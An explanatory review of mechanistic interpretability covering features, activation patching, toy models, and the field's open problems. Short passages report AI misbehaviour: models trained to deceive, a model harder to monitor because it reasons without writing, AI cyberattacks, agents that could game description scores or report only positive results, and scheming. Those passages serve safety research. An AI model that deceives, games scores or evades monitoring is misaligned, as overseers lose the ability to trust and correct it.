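# Open problems in mechanistic interpretability and the role of toy models

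## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and what counts as a toy model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Rather than writing a network's abilities by hand, engineers design a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network performs well. This produces a program that works but that nobody can read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, gives a working definition of understanding as knowing a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. Mechanistic work tries to explain how a network solves a whole class of problems, whereas much earlier interpretability work tried to explain why a model had made one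 particular decision.

### Inside a network

A network's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers that training sets. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change from one input to the next while the parameters stay the same. *Paper Summary*, a 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares the parameters to a program's code and treats the activations as the inputs and outputs of its computations.

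The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. With ReLU, a neuron computes ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are inputs, the w's and b are parameters, and the result is an activation. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same input, and a network is a stack of layers.

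Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which consists of ordinary neurons. Finally, the model converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

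The residual stream connects a transformer's layers. Each layer reads the vector it receives, computes something and adds the result back to that vector. The vector at a given position is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all the layers communicate through it. Whatever an early layer adds stays available until a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

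Attention layers contain several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's. Each head determines which positions to read from and, separately, what to copy from them. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts the next word at the last position, that of "in". The information about the tower enters several positions earlier, and only attention can move it to the last position.

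### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a noun being plural or part of an image containing a curve. Features often correspond to directions in the network's activations, meaning fixed patterns across many numbers that grow stronger as the property does. In the classic example, which uses word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The concept of a feature is loosely defined, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing firmly to any. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one behaviour.

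Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes networks much harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. This overlap does limited harm as long as few features are active at once.

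### Ablation and activation patching

Reading a network's activations can show that some information is present, but researchers have to intervene in the network's computation to show that the network uses it.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Ablation means switching off one part of the model, perhaps by setting an attention head's output to zero, and running the prompt again. If the probability of "Paris" falls sharply, the head probably mattered. If it doesn't change, either the head didn't contribute to this prediction or another part of the model compensated for its loss. When the probability does fall, the unusual input may be part of the cause, because the later layers may never have received a zero from that head during training.

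Activation patching puts in a real activation from another prompt instead. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", to which the answer is "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run.

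If the third run produces "Paris", the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two answers. Using nearly the same prompts, Lincroft and colleagues show that copying the layer 20 activation above the word "Tower" into the Colosseum run was enough to change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

Partial effects need a scale. Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The effect of a patch is then

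(D in the patched run − D in the Colosseum run) ÷ (D in the Eiffel Tower run − D in the Colosseum run),

so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. With invented figures: if D is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and 2 after the patch, the effect is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Researchers repeat the measurement for every component they care about and look for the ones that stand out.

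Patching from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run shows what restores a behaviour, and patching the other way shows what breaks it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) treats this distinction as crucial to using the method properly. The two directions can give different results. If two heads each carry enough information to produce "Paris", either one can restore the answer, but corrupting just one of them may break nothing. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that because both prompts call for the name of a city, patching between them reveals nothing about how the model determines that the answer should be a city.

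The method is also less standardized than its three steps suggest. Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" instead of swapping in another landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found that the peak effect among the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap. They recommend the swap because it keeps the model's inputs similar to its training data.

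### The three steps of reverse engineering

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decompose the network into simpler parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions.

Networks are hard to decompose into useful parts. The obvious parts are neurons, heads and layers, but polysemantic neurons make poor units of explanation, and attention heads have a similar problem. A single computation can also be spread over several heads, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found in a small language model. Researchers therefore train tools to find better parts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into simple components, only a few of which the network needs on any one input.

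Researchers describe a part by asking what activates it and what effects it has when active. The most common method is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. This method can mislead badly, as in an experiment Sharkey and colleagues cite on BERT, a Google language model. People read quite different meanings into the same direction depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

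A description of what part of a network does is only a hypothesis, and researchers validate it by drawing predictions from it and checking them. If a set of neurons really detects curves, a researcher should be able to replace it with a handmade curve detector without changing the network's behavior much. One team did this with a vision model. If a check fails, the researcher goes back to the description, or to the decomposition it was based on. Sharkey and colleagues criticize the field for often skipping this step and treating hypotheses as conclusions.

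### Four kinds of toy model

A toy model is a network that researchers deliberately make small or simple to study how it works. The term covers quite different networks, and a useful way to distinguish them is by how much the researcher knows at the start.

When an idealised network is trained on invented data, the researcher knows the features because they defined them. One network in *Toy Models of Superposition* takes in 20 numbers, each representing an imaginary feature. It compresses them into 5 numbers using h = Wx, then reconstructs the original 20 using x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W has 100 entries and b has 20, so the network has 120 parameters. The network isolates one phenomenon for study and has no practical use. The paper states that it is unclear how far its results extend to real networks.

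When researchers train a small network on an algorithmic task, they know what it is meant to compute but not how it does it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so the team could train the network on 30 per cent of them and test it on all the others.

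*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a human-written program directly into the weights of a transformer, with no training. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the sequence x, a, c, x gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks. Because researchers already know the correct explanation of a network like this, they can use it to check the results of interpretability tools. However, these networks are unnaturally tidy, because the compiler reserves separate space in the residual stream for every variable.

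A tiny language model trained on real text gives the researcher no such advantage. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They call it, more or less, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". The two-layer models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues examined in 2021 were simpler in one respect, since they had attention heads but no MLP layers. The team left out the MLP layers partly because it had made so little progress in understanding them.

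A model organism is slightly different from all of these, although researchers use the term loosely. In AI safety research it usually means a model trained to show a chosen behaviour, such as deceiving its users, so that researchers can study the behaviour or test whether some method detects it. The model can be large. Sharkey and colleagues use the term in a sense closer to that of biology, where a model organism is a species, like the fruit fly, that many laboratories study in depth. GPT-2 partly fits that description. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) uses the term for tiny language models trained on children's stories, which are toy models in the sense above.

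### From ten parameters to trillions

The smallest networks in current debates come from *AlgZoo*, a collection that the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. Its models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and one family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) trained considerably larger models on simple synthetic stories to see how small a network could be and still write coherent English.

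| Parameters | Network |
|---|---|
| 10 | ARC's network for lists of two numbers |
| 32 | The same design for lists of three; the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands |
| 120 | The superposition model with 20 features and 5 dimensions |
| 432 | ARC's network for lists of ten, which it has tried and failed to explain fully |
| About 227,000 | The one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113 |
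| 1 million to 33 million | The *TinyStories* models |
| 67 million | The four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed |
| 1.5 billion | GPT-2 XL |
| Up to trillions | The largest language models |

The gaps in size between these models are very uneven. A trillion-parameter model is about 15,000 times the size of the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, and more than two billion times the size of the 432-parameter network that ARC could not fully explain.

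### The dispute

Researchers disagree about where on this ladder to work and how complete an explanation to demand. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues for trying to understand fully how neural networks work, a goal called ambitious interpretability. ARC has a similar goal but thinks supporters of ambitious interpretability have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. It expects that networks with a few hundred parameters will have to become easy to explain before anyone can fully explain one with billions. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) describes his Google DeepMind team's move to what he calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a practical safety problem, work on today's models, prefer simple methods when they work,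 and judge the results by measurable progress on the problem rather than by how much of the network they have explained.

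## The main open problems

Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers, wrote a useful review of the field's unsolved problems, which they released in January 2025 and published in a journal that September. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field again that November, and comparing the two shows how the field has changed.

Whether researchers can study a problem in a toy model also matters to the dispute over model size. The small network has to present the same difficulty as a large one and offer a better way to check the answer.

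### Dividing a network into parts

In early 2025 the most popular tool for dividing a network into parts was the sparse autoencoder. One way to test an autoencoder is to replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. When OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 using an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million items, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but one large enough to hold an item for every piece of data would explain nothing.

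The items don't always match concepts, either. An item that appears to stand for words beginning with "e" may fail to activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant item activates instead. The contents of the dictionary also depend on the training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack a good item for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. Sharkey and colleagues make the more basic objection that an autoencoder splits up a network's activations but doesn't explain the mechanisms that produce them.

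Parameter decomposition responds directly to that last objection. Other researchers train networks that are easier to decompose, for instance by forcing most of the weights to zero. Earlier attempts to train for interpretable activations mostly reduced performance and let superposition return in another form. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether the newer methods can ever give complete understanding. Researchers still disagree about whether superposition describes real networks or is only a convenient picture of them.

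A computation can be spread over several attention heads, so a researcher who studies a single head may see fragments of several computations. Researchers developed autoencoders to find features that overlap among the neurons of one layer, and it isn't obvious how to apply them across heads. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually learned to continue repeated patterns, and the heads' contributions largely added up. Small models suit this problem well because a researcher can test every combination of heads switched on and off, and a layer of eight heads has only 256 combinations.

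Toy models help less with decomposition in general. Researchers can train a network on invented features to check whether a method recovers the parts they put in, but this can't show that large models have parts of the same kind.

### Describing what a part does

An early shortcut for studying a component's effects was the logit lens, which converts the residual stream partway through a model directly into token scores, skipping the remaining layers. This captures the component's direct effect on the output but misses its effects through later layers.

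Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, instead reads out concepts from intermediate layers using derivatives, which measure how a small change in one vector alters another. It averages these derivatives over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute mostly noise. Their version groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate estimate to each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, although they present the work as preliminary.

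Another approach is to train a second model to put activations into words. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* describes one such system, the Predictive Concept Decoder, trained on about 100 million tokens of web text. It compresses a model's activations into 16 concepts and predicts the model's behaviour from those alone, so a reader can trace each answer to particular concepts. Barez objects that a system trained to predict accurately might still produce explanations that sound right but don't help an expert catch a mistake.

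### Automating the descriptions

A dictionary can hold millions of items, far too many for people to describe by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2, and most later systems follow the same steps:

1. Collect passages that strongly activate a neuron or dictionary item, and have a language model write a description of what they share.
2. Give the description and some new text to a second model, which predicts how strongly each token will activate the item.
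3. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The correlation between them is the description's score.

If the description is "Python code that reads or writes files", the second model should predict high activations on a line that opens a file and low ones on a recipe. Predicting a number for every token is expensive. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that Delphi, a system from the research group EleutherAI, cut the cost about 150-fold by using open-source models and an easier test called detection, in which the second model only judges whether a passage fits the description.

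*Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that different scores reward different mistakes. Suppose an item activates on every breed of dog. The description "poodles" does badly on detection because it misses the passages about terriers. To score clarity, a model writes new passages from the description and checks whether they activate the item. "Poodles" does well on this score because every passage about poodles will activate the item. The description "pets" does well on detection but worse on clarity, since some of the new passages will be about cats. A third score, faithfulness, measures the item's effects. It compares the text a model writes when researchers amplify the item with the text it writes when they ablate it, to see which fits the description.

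None of these scores compares a description with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct description of an item in a real model. *DECODE* (2026) points out that the scores can disagree about the same description, and that a low score doesn't show what went wrong. The describing model may have missed the pattern, or the autoencoder may have produced an item with no single meaning.

A high score can also be misleading. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that in its evaluation data the token at the centre of a passage carried on average 68 per cent of an item's activation. A scorer can therefore do well by guessing that the activation peaks at the centre. To test this, the researchers joined four snippets together, so that the peaks fell at four places instead of one. Guessing the centre of each snippet without any description scored 0.496, compared with 0.476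 for a scorer that used the descriptions.

Descriptions can also be accurate without being specific. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) tested automated descriptions of features in a model that controls robots. It measured how well each description separated video clips that activated a feature from clips that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.76. One description scored 0.97, but descriptions of other features scored 0.92 on the same clips, because several features responded to similar movements. Another scored 0.42, worse than chance. The study concludes that the method works in aggregate but that each description is only a hypothesis.

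In general, these tools seem best used to point researchers to items worth examining, and a safety argument shouldn't rest on a single label. The scores are also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right parts, since people can find plausible descriptions even for arbitrary directions in a network's activations. Barez and colleagues recommend that human experts check a random sample of descriptions, perhaps 5 per cent, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. They also recommend testing the tools on components whose function is already known. Compiled toy models have such components. There is little reason to trust a tool on a large network if it fails on these tidy ones, but passing is weaker evidence that it will work on a large network.

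### Validating an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues list several ways to test an explanation besides building a replacement part by hand, such as using it to predict activations or when the model will fail. The most demanding test is to use the explanation for a practical task and outperform methods that require no understanding of the network. Interpretability tools had not consistently passed that test when the review appeared.

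Circuit research shows how a weaker test can mislead. Researchers usually choose a task, use patching to find the components that matter, and measure how closely those components alone reproduce the model's behaviour, which is called faithfulness. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit can match the model's average performance but reproduce its behaviour poorly on individual examples. For instance, a circuit whose output is three points too high on half the prompts and three points too low on the other half matches the model's average exactly. They also found that faithfulness scores depend on how researchers ablate components. Some components take over only when others fail, so a search for the components the model normally uses will miss them.

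The choice of tasks also makes the method look better than it is. Researchers have mostly picked behaviours that looked simple to define and study, and attempts on less convenient ones have been less successful. Since the review, Barez and colleagues have proposed a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an explanation is complete. Small networks have their clearest advantage on this problem, because a researcher can sometimes check an explanation against a known program or against every possible input.

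### How mechanisms form during training

Most interpretability studies examine a network only after training. Studying it during training can show when a mechanism appears and whether it produced a particular ability.

The best-known case is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Given A B C A B, the head attends to what followed the earlier A B, and the model predicts C. To find out when models acquire such abilities, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so the difference shows how much the model gains from the extra context. In the models they studied, this difference changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed, while the overall loss curve showed only a small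 bump.

The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so the researchers intervened. An induction circuit normally needs two layers. A head in one layer records which token came before each position, and a head in a later layer uses that record. When the researchers built the first step into the architecture, one-layer models learned to use context in a way they otherwise never do, and the change came earlier in deeper models. Barez and colleagues note that ablating a head in a finished model can't supply this kind of evidence, because it shows only that the model depends on the head at that point.

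A sudden change in a network's behaviour can hide gradual changes inside it. In grokking, a network soon fits its training examples but does little better than chance on new ones for a long time, until its accuracy on them jumps. In the network trained on modular addition, measurements based on the finished algorithm showed that it had been forming throughout this period. The jump came when the algorithm was complete and the network was losing its memorised answers. Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorising and general circuits, in which training favours whichever achieves the same result with smaller weights. From this theory they predicted, and then observed, that a network that has generalised can go back to memorising and that some networks generalise only partly.

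Singular learning theory offers a more general way to follow such changes. It starts from the fact that many different parameter settings can make a network compute the same function. For a given minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means a flatter minimum and, in effect, a simpler model.

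For example, if a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w², the loss is within ε of the minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range extends to the fourth root of ε in each direction, and λ is 1/4. With ε at 0.0001, w can move 0.01 from the minimum in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Real networks have far too many parameters for this calculation, so researchers estimate λ by random sampling around the trained weights.

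Wang and colleagues estimated this coefficient for individual heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Heads of the same type had similar values, which changed in similar ways over training. Heads with high values tended to memorise common sequences of tokens, while those with low values tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. The team didn't have to specify the types of head in advance, and they found a previously undocumented circuit for common token sequences. However, the method requires a lot of computation, and researchers have so far demonstrated it only on toy models.

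In their review, Sharkey and colleagues said that theories of this kind had not yet given interpretability researchers much they could easily use. The main obstacle now is that almost all the evidence is gathered after training, when researchers find a transition and match it to a change in some internal measure. Nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition. Nor has anyone shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large language models, which train on far more data and repeat it much less.

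Some findings come from more realistic models. In a language model trained to fill in missing words, attention to grammatical relations emerged before the model's scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing that attention delayed the improvement. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues found that they could predict from a model's activations how well aligned it would be after fine-tuning, a further round of training. But Barez and colleagues know of no published system that monitors a training run at scale, intervenes when an internal measure leaves its acceptable range, and checks that the intervention worked.

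An explanation can also become wrong as training continues. Some induction heads later change function, so an explanation tested on one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

Experiments on training are practical with small models because researchers can retrain them many times, changing one thing each time. The field still lacks a prediction made on small models and then confirmed in a large training run.

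### Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

Testing can cover only a finite number of inputs. Sharkey and colleagues hope that knowledge of mechanisms will eventually support stronger claims, such as that a model contains nothing that would make it deliberately misbehave. That would require researchers to identify every component in the network and describe each at least roughly. The strongest claims would be mathematically proven for all inputs of some kind. Gross and colleagues proved bounds on the accuracy of a one-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, but with great difficulty.

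Some recent progress on forecasting did not rely on any knowledge of mechanisms. Jones and colleagues (2025) used the queries most likely to produce harmful answers in a small sample to estimate the risk for up to a thousand times as many queries. Statistical forecasts like this work best when later queries resemble the sampled ones, so mechanistic methods have the most to add when the inputs are of a new kind.

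Toy models are weakest for studying how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. In modular addition, for example, someone can check every pair of numbers, which leaves no unfamiliar inputs. A small network can show whether a proof technique works at all, but it has little of the variety that makes a large model's behaviour hard to predict.

### Monitoring, editing and policy

Sharkey and colleagues judged that monitoring was feasible even with shallow descriptions. A detector that activates both when a model is reading about deception and when it is deceiving someone will raise false alarms, but it can still catch the deception. A related proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag an output that a model had produced by an unusual mechanism, even if nobody could interpret that mechanism. It would still need a reliable way to tell mechanisms apart.

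Editing a model requires more, because a researcher who wants to remove a dangerous piece of knowledge has to find all of it and leave everything else intact. At the time of the review, attempts to do this by altering activations had not matched other methods, and later studies had found flaws in ROME, a well-known technique for rewriting individual facts in a model's weights.

The review found that plans for governing advanced AI rarely specified how understanding a model's mechanisms would help carry them out. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Interpretability could help with both, but only if its results are reliable. The review also warned against overselling the field. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the UK House of Lords that recent advances had solved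 the "black box" problem, a claim the review calls false.

Demand for monitoring has since grown. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor by reading what it writes. Another is the need to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers. Researchers can test editing methods on toy models, but they must study such misbehaviour in models capable of it.

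### Using AI agents as researchers

In early 2025, programs could automate separate steps of interpretability research, such as describing dictionary items or finding the components involved in a task, but people still had to work out what those components did together. By 2026, researchers were building agents to run whole projects. In *Mechanist* (2026), one agent proposes hypotheses, and another designs and runs an experiment for each, using a library of 32 interpretability methods. The system records its findings and open questions so that later rounds don't repeat earlier work. It ran four case studies using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

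Other systems do narrower tasks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents HYVE, an agent that explains how the components of a circuit work together, the step people had to do themselves with earlier tools. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that looks for new features and explains known ones. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that do research with sparse autoencoders.

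*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with human researchers, though in a neighbouring field. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods and tested them in training runs of about 30 minutes. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

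The same may well not happen in interpretability. Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks, so they could judge each fix by an objective score. They cite an argument that automated research is more dangerous where results depend on flawed human judgement, because errors can go unnoticed. Explanations of large models depend more on such judgement. An agent rewarded for high description scores might learn to exploit the position of the central token instead of improving its explanations. Barez and colleagues also warn that language models may report only positive results, and that errors could build up if developers use automated findings to improve the same models that produce them.

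Agents therefore reduce the labour involved but don't settle what counts as a correct explanation. Researchers can now also use small networks to score an agent, testing it on networks whose workings they already know before they trust it with a model that nobody understands. Some teams are also building agents that check interpretability findings against the underlying code and data.

### What became of Nanda's 200 problems

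In December 2022 Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list meant to give researchers projects they could start on. It covers nine areas: toy language models, circuits "in the wild", algorithmic problems, superposition, training dynamics, tools and automation, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn. A researcher can finish one of these projects without settling the larger question behind it. Many of the list's themes reappear in the 2025 review, but the review concentrates on gaps in methods and theory.

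Tools and the study of learned features have advanced the most. Programs now search for circuits and describe components automatically, and Anthropic has extracted millions of features from a commercial model. Researchers can therefore find and label features at scale, but these methods do not establish whether the features are the units the model really uses. Work on algorithmic problems has produced some of the field's most detailed explanations, including one of how a network performs modular addition.

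Image models and reinforcement learning now receive less attention as separate topics. Sharkey and colleagues give neither its own section in their review. They instead raise the broader concern that most findings come from a few model families and may not apply to others.

Superposition, training dynamics and circuits in the wild remain open problems, as does the value of toy language models, which Nanda argued for at length in the list. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains his team's later turn to pragmatic work. The change reflects a different view of which problems deserve effort, and doesn't mean that the old ones have been solved.

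### Where the choice of model size matters most

The two camps have little to disagree about on some of these problems. Monitoring a deployed model eventually requires working on that model, and it is reasonable to start checking a description tool on a network whose workings are known.

The choice between toy models and large ones matters most for decomposition, because a mistaken idea of a network's basic parts would affect every later step. Researchers can easily test such ideas on toy models, but toy models may also be the source of the mistake. The choice matters nearly as much for validation. Researchers can demand a complete explanation of a small network but usually have to accept a partial one of a large model, and they disagree about how much a partial explanation is worth. In studying training dynamics, researchers can repeat experiments on small models to establish causes, but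 whether the same causes operate at scale is still unknown. Sharkey and colleagues recommend pursuing scientific and engineering goals in parallel, because a field that studied only toy models, or only selected behaviours of larger ones, might develop methods that fail in the settings where safety matters.

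## The case for starting with small models

Some of the reasons supporters give for studying small models show only that these models are useful. Others suggest that researchers must understand small models before they can understand large ones.

### Easier to trace and to check

A small network leaves less room for complicated processing between input and output. In a one-layer transformer, each MLP neuron adds its output directly to the vector that becomes the token scores, and no later layer uses it. A researcher can therefore work out from the weights which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. In a model with 50 layers, a neuron near the start also influences many later neurons and attention heads, so the researcher may learn very little from its direct effect on the scores.

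Another advantage of compiled and hand-built networks is that researchers already know the correct explanation of how they work. The *Martian Interpretability Challenge*, a call for research on the field's core problems, points out that researchers often compare new methods only with each other, test them on hand-picked examples, or judge results by eye. It argues for benchmarks that score methods against a known mechanism, practical results, or both.

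Small networks also let researchers develop new methods with little compute. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay on toy models in neuroscience, describes researchers who used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one neuron or connection at a time gives an inaccurate picture of how a network works. For instance, if two parts carry the same information, one can hide the loss of the other. The researchers proposed silencing different combinations of parts instead, and later applied the method to a model with 56 billion parameters.

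The Transmitter's essay also argues that if a method fails on a toy model, it is hard to see why the problem would disappear in a larger one. That is usually reasonable, but a small network may lack what the method is designed to find. For example, a tool that describes features by comparing passages of text cannot be used on a network that only ranks numbers. Failure is evidence against a method when the small network contains the kind of structure the method is meant to detect and the method misses it.

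### Nanda's argument for toy language models

In his 2022 list of open problems, Nanda argued that toy language models could help interpretability research. He had trained and released 12 of them, with one to four layers each.

His first reason was that circuits found in small models might also appear in larger ones. This depends on universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. His main example was the induction head, which researchers discovered in two-layer models and then found in every model they examined.

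Many of the projects Nanda suggested involve adding one layer at a time and looking for what the larger model can do that the smaller one can't. For example, an induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token. But "Claire" may be one token when a space comes before it and two, "Cl" and "aire", when there is no space. Simple matching would then miss the repetition. Nanda suggested checking whether a three-layer model can handle this case when a two-layer model can't, and if so, how.

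His second reason, which he was less sure of, was that researchers might learn from toy models how to reverse-engineer networks in general. He had learned from work on two-layer models to treat the residual stream as central and to separate where an attention head attends from what it copies, and both ideas seemed to apply to larger models. But he warned that toy models could be misleading, and that some techniques that worked well on them seemed to work less well elsewhere. At the time, he knew of no published example of a fully understood neuron in a transformer.

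Nanda guessed that enough of what researchers learned from toy models would carry over to larger ones to justify a significant amount of work, as long as they carefully tested how much did. He considered this an open scientific question and thought that being proved wrong would teach him something important about transformers. He argued only that toy models were worth exploring, so his team's later turn to pragmatic work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't contradict him.

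### Gao's ambitious vision

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 as a personal view. He values small models as a way to reach full understanding.

Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger. A programmer without one adds lines that print a few values, runs the program, and guesses again. Each run gives only a partial picture, which can mislead. A debugger lets the programmer look inside the running program, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way with questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether the model is scheming (only pretending to share its developers' aims).

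The other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from today's models. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it.

This second reason supports deep understanding of networks of any size. It favours small ones only if they are easier to understand deeply and that understanding stays useful when architectures change. Some of what researchers have learned from small transformers wouldn't stay useful, since knowledge of the residual stream doesn't help with a network that lacks one. Knowledge of how to explain networks in general might last longer. ARC's networks for finding the second-largest number are a test of that, because they are recurrent networks, which read a list one number at a time, rather than transformers.

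Gao admits that nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding but argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. For one proposed metric, researchers simulate each feature's activations from a written explanation, as in automated scoring, but then replace the model's real activations with the simulated ones. If the explanations are good, the model should perform about as well as before. This test is harder to pass than one that requires only a high correlation with the real activations, because the errors must also not damage the model's predictions.

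Another way to test a circuit is causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs wherever their explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. If performance falls, the explanation is incomplete.

Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics available. Researchers therefore have to use weaker metrics and gradually make them stricter. Gao thinks the field gives them little incentive to do this, since a more rigorous paper may present a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. Scores of zero leave plenty of room for improvement, but they would also be expected if the goal were impossible. Gao accepts that it might be impossible, but thinks the possible benefit justifies trying.

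As evidence of progress, Gao compares recent results with a 2022 study of how GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit in that study included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't cover the MLP layers. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team works with weight-sparse transformers, which it trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so part of the improvement comes from studying a different kind of network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says it is still a long way from explaining the company's most powerful models.

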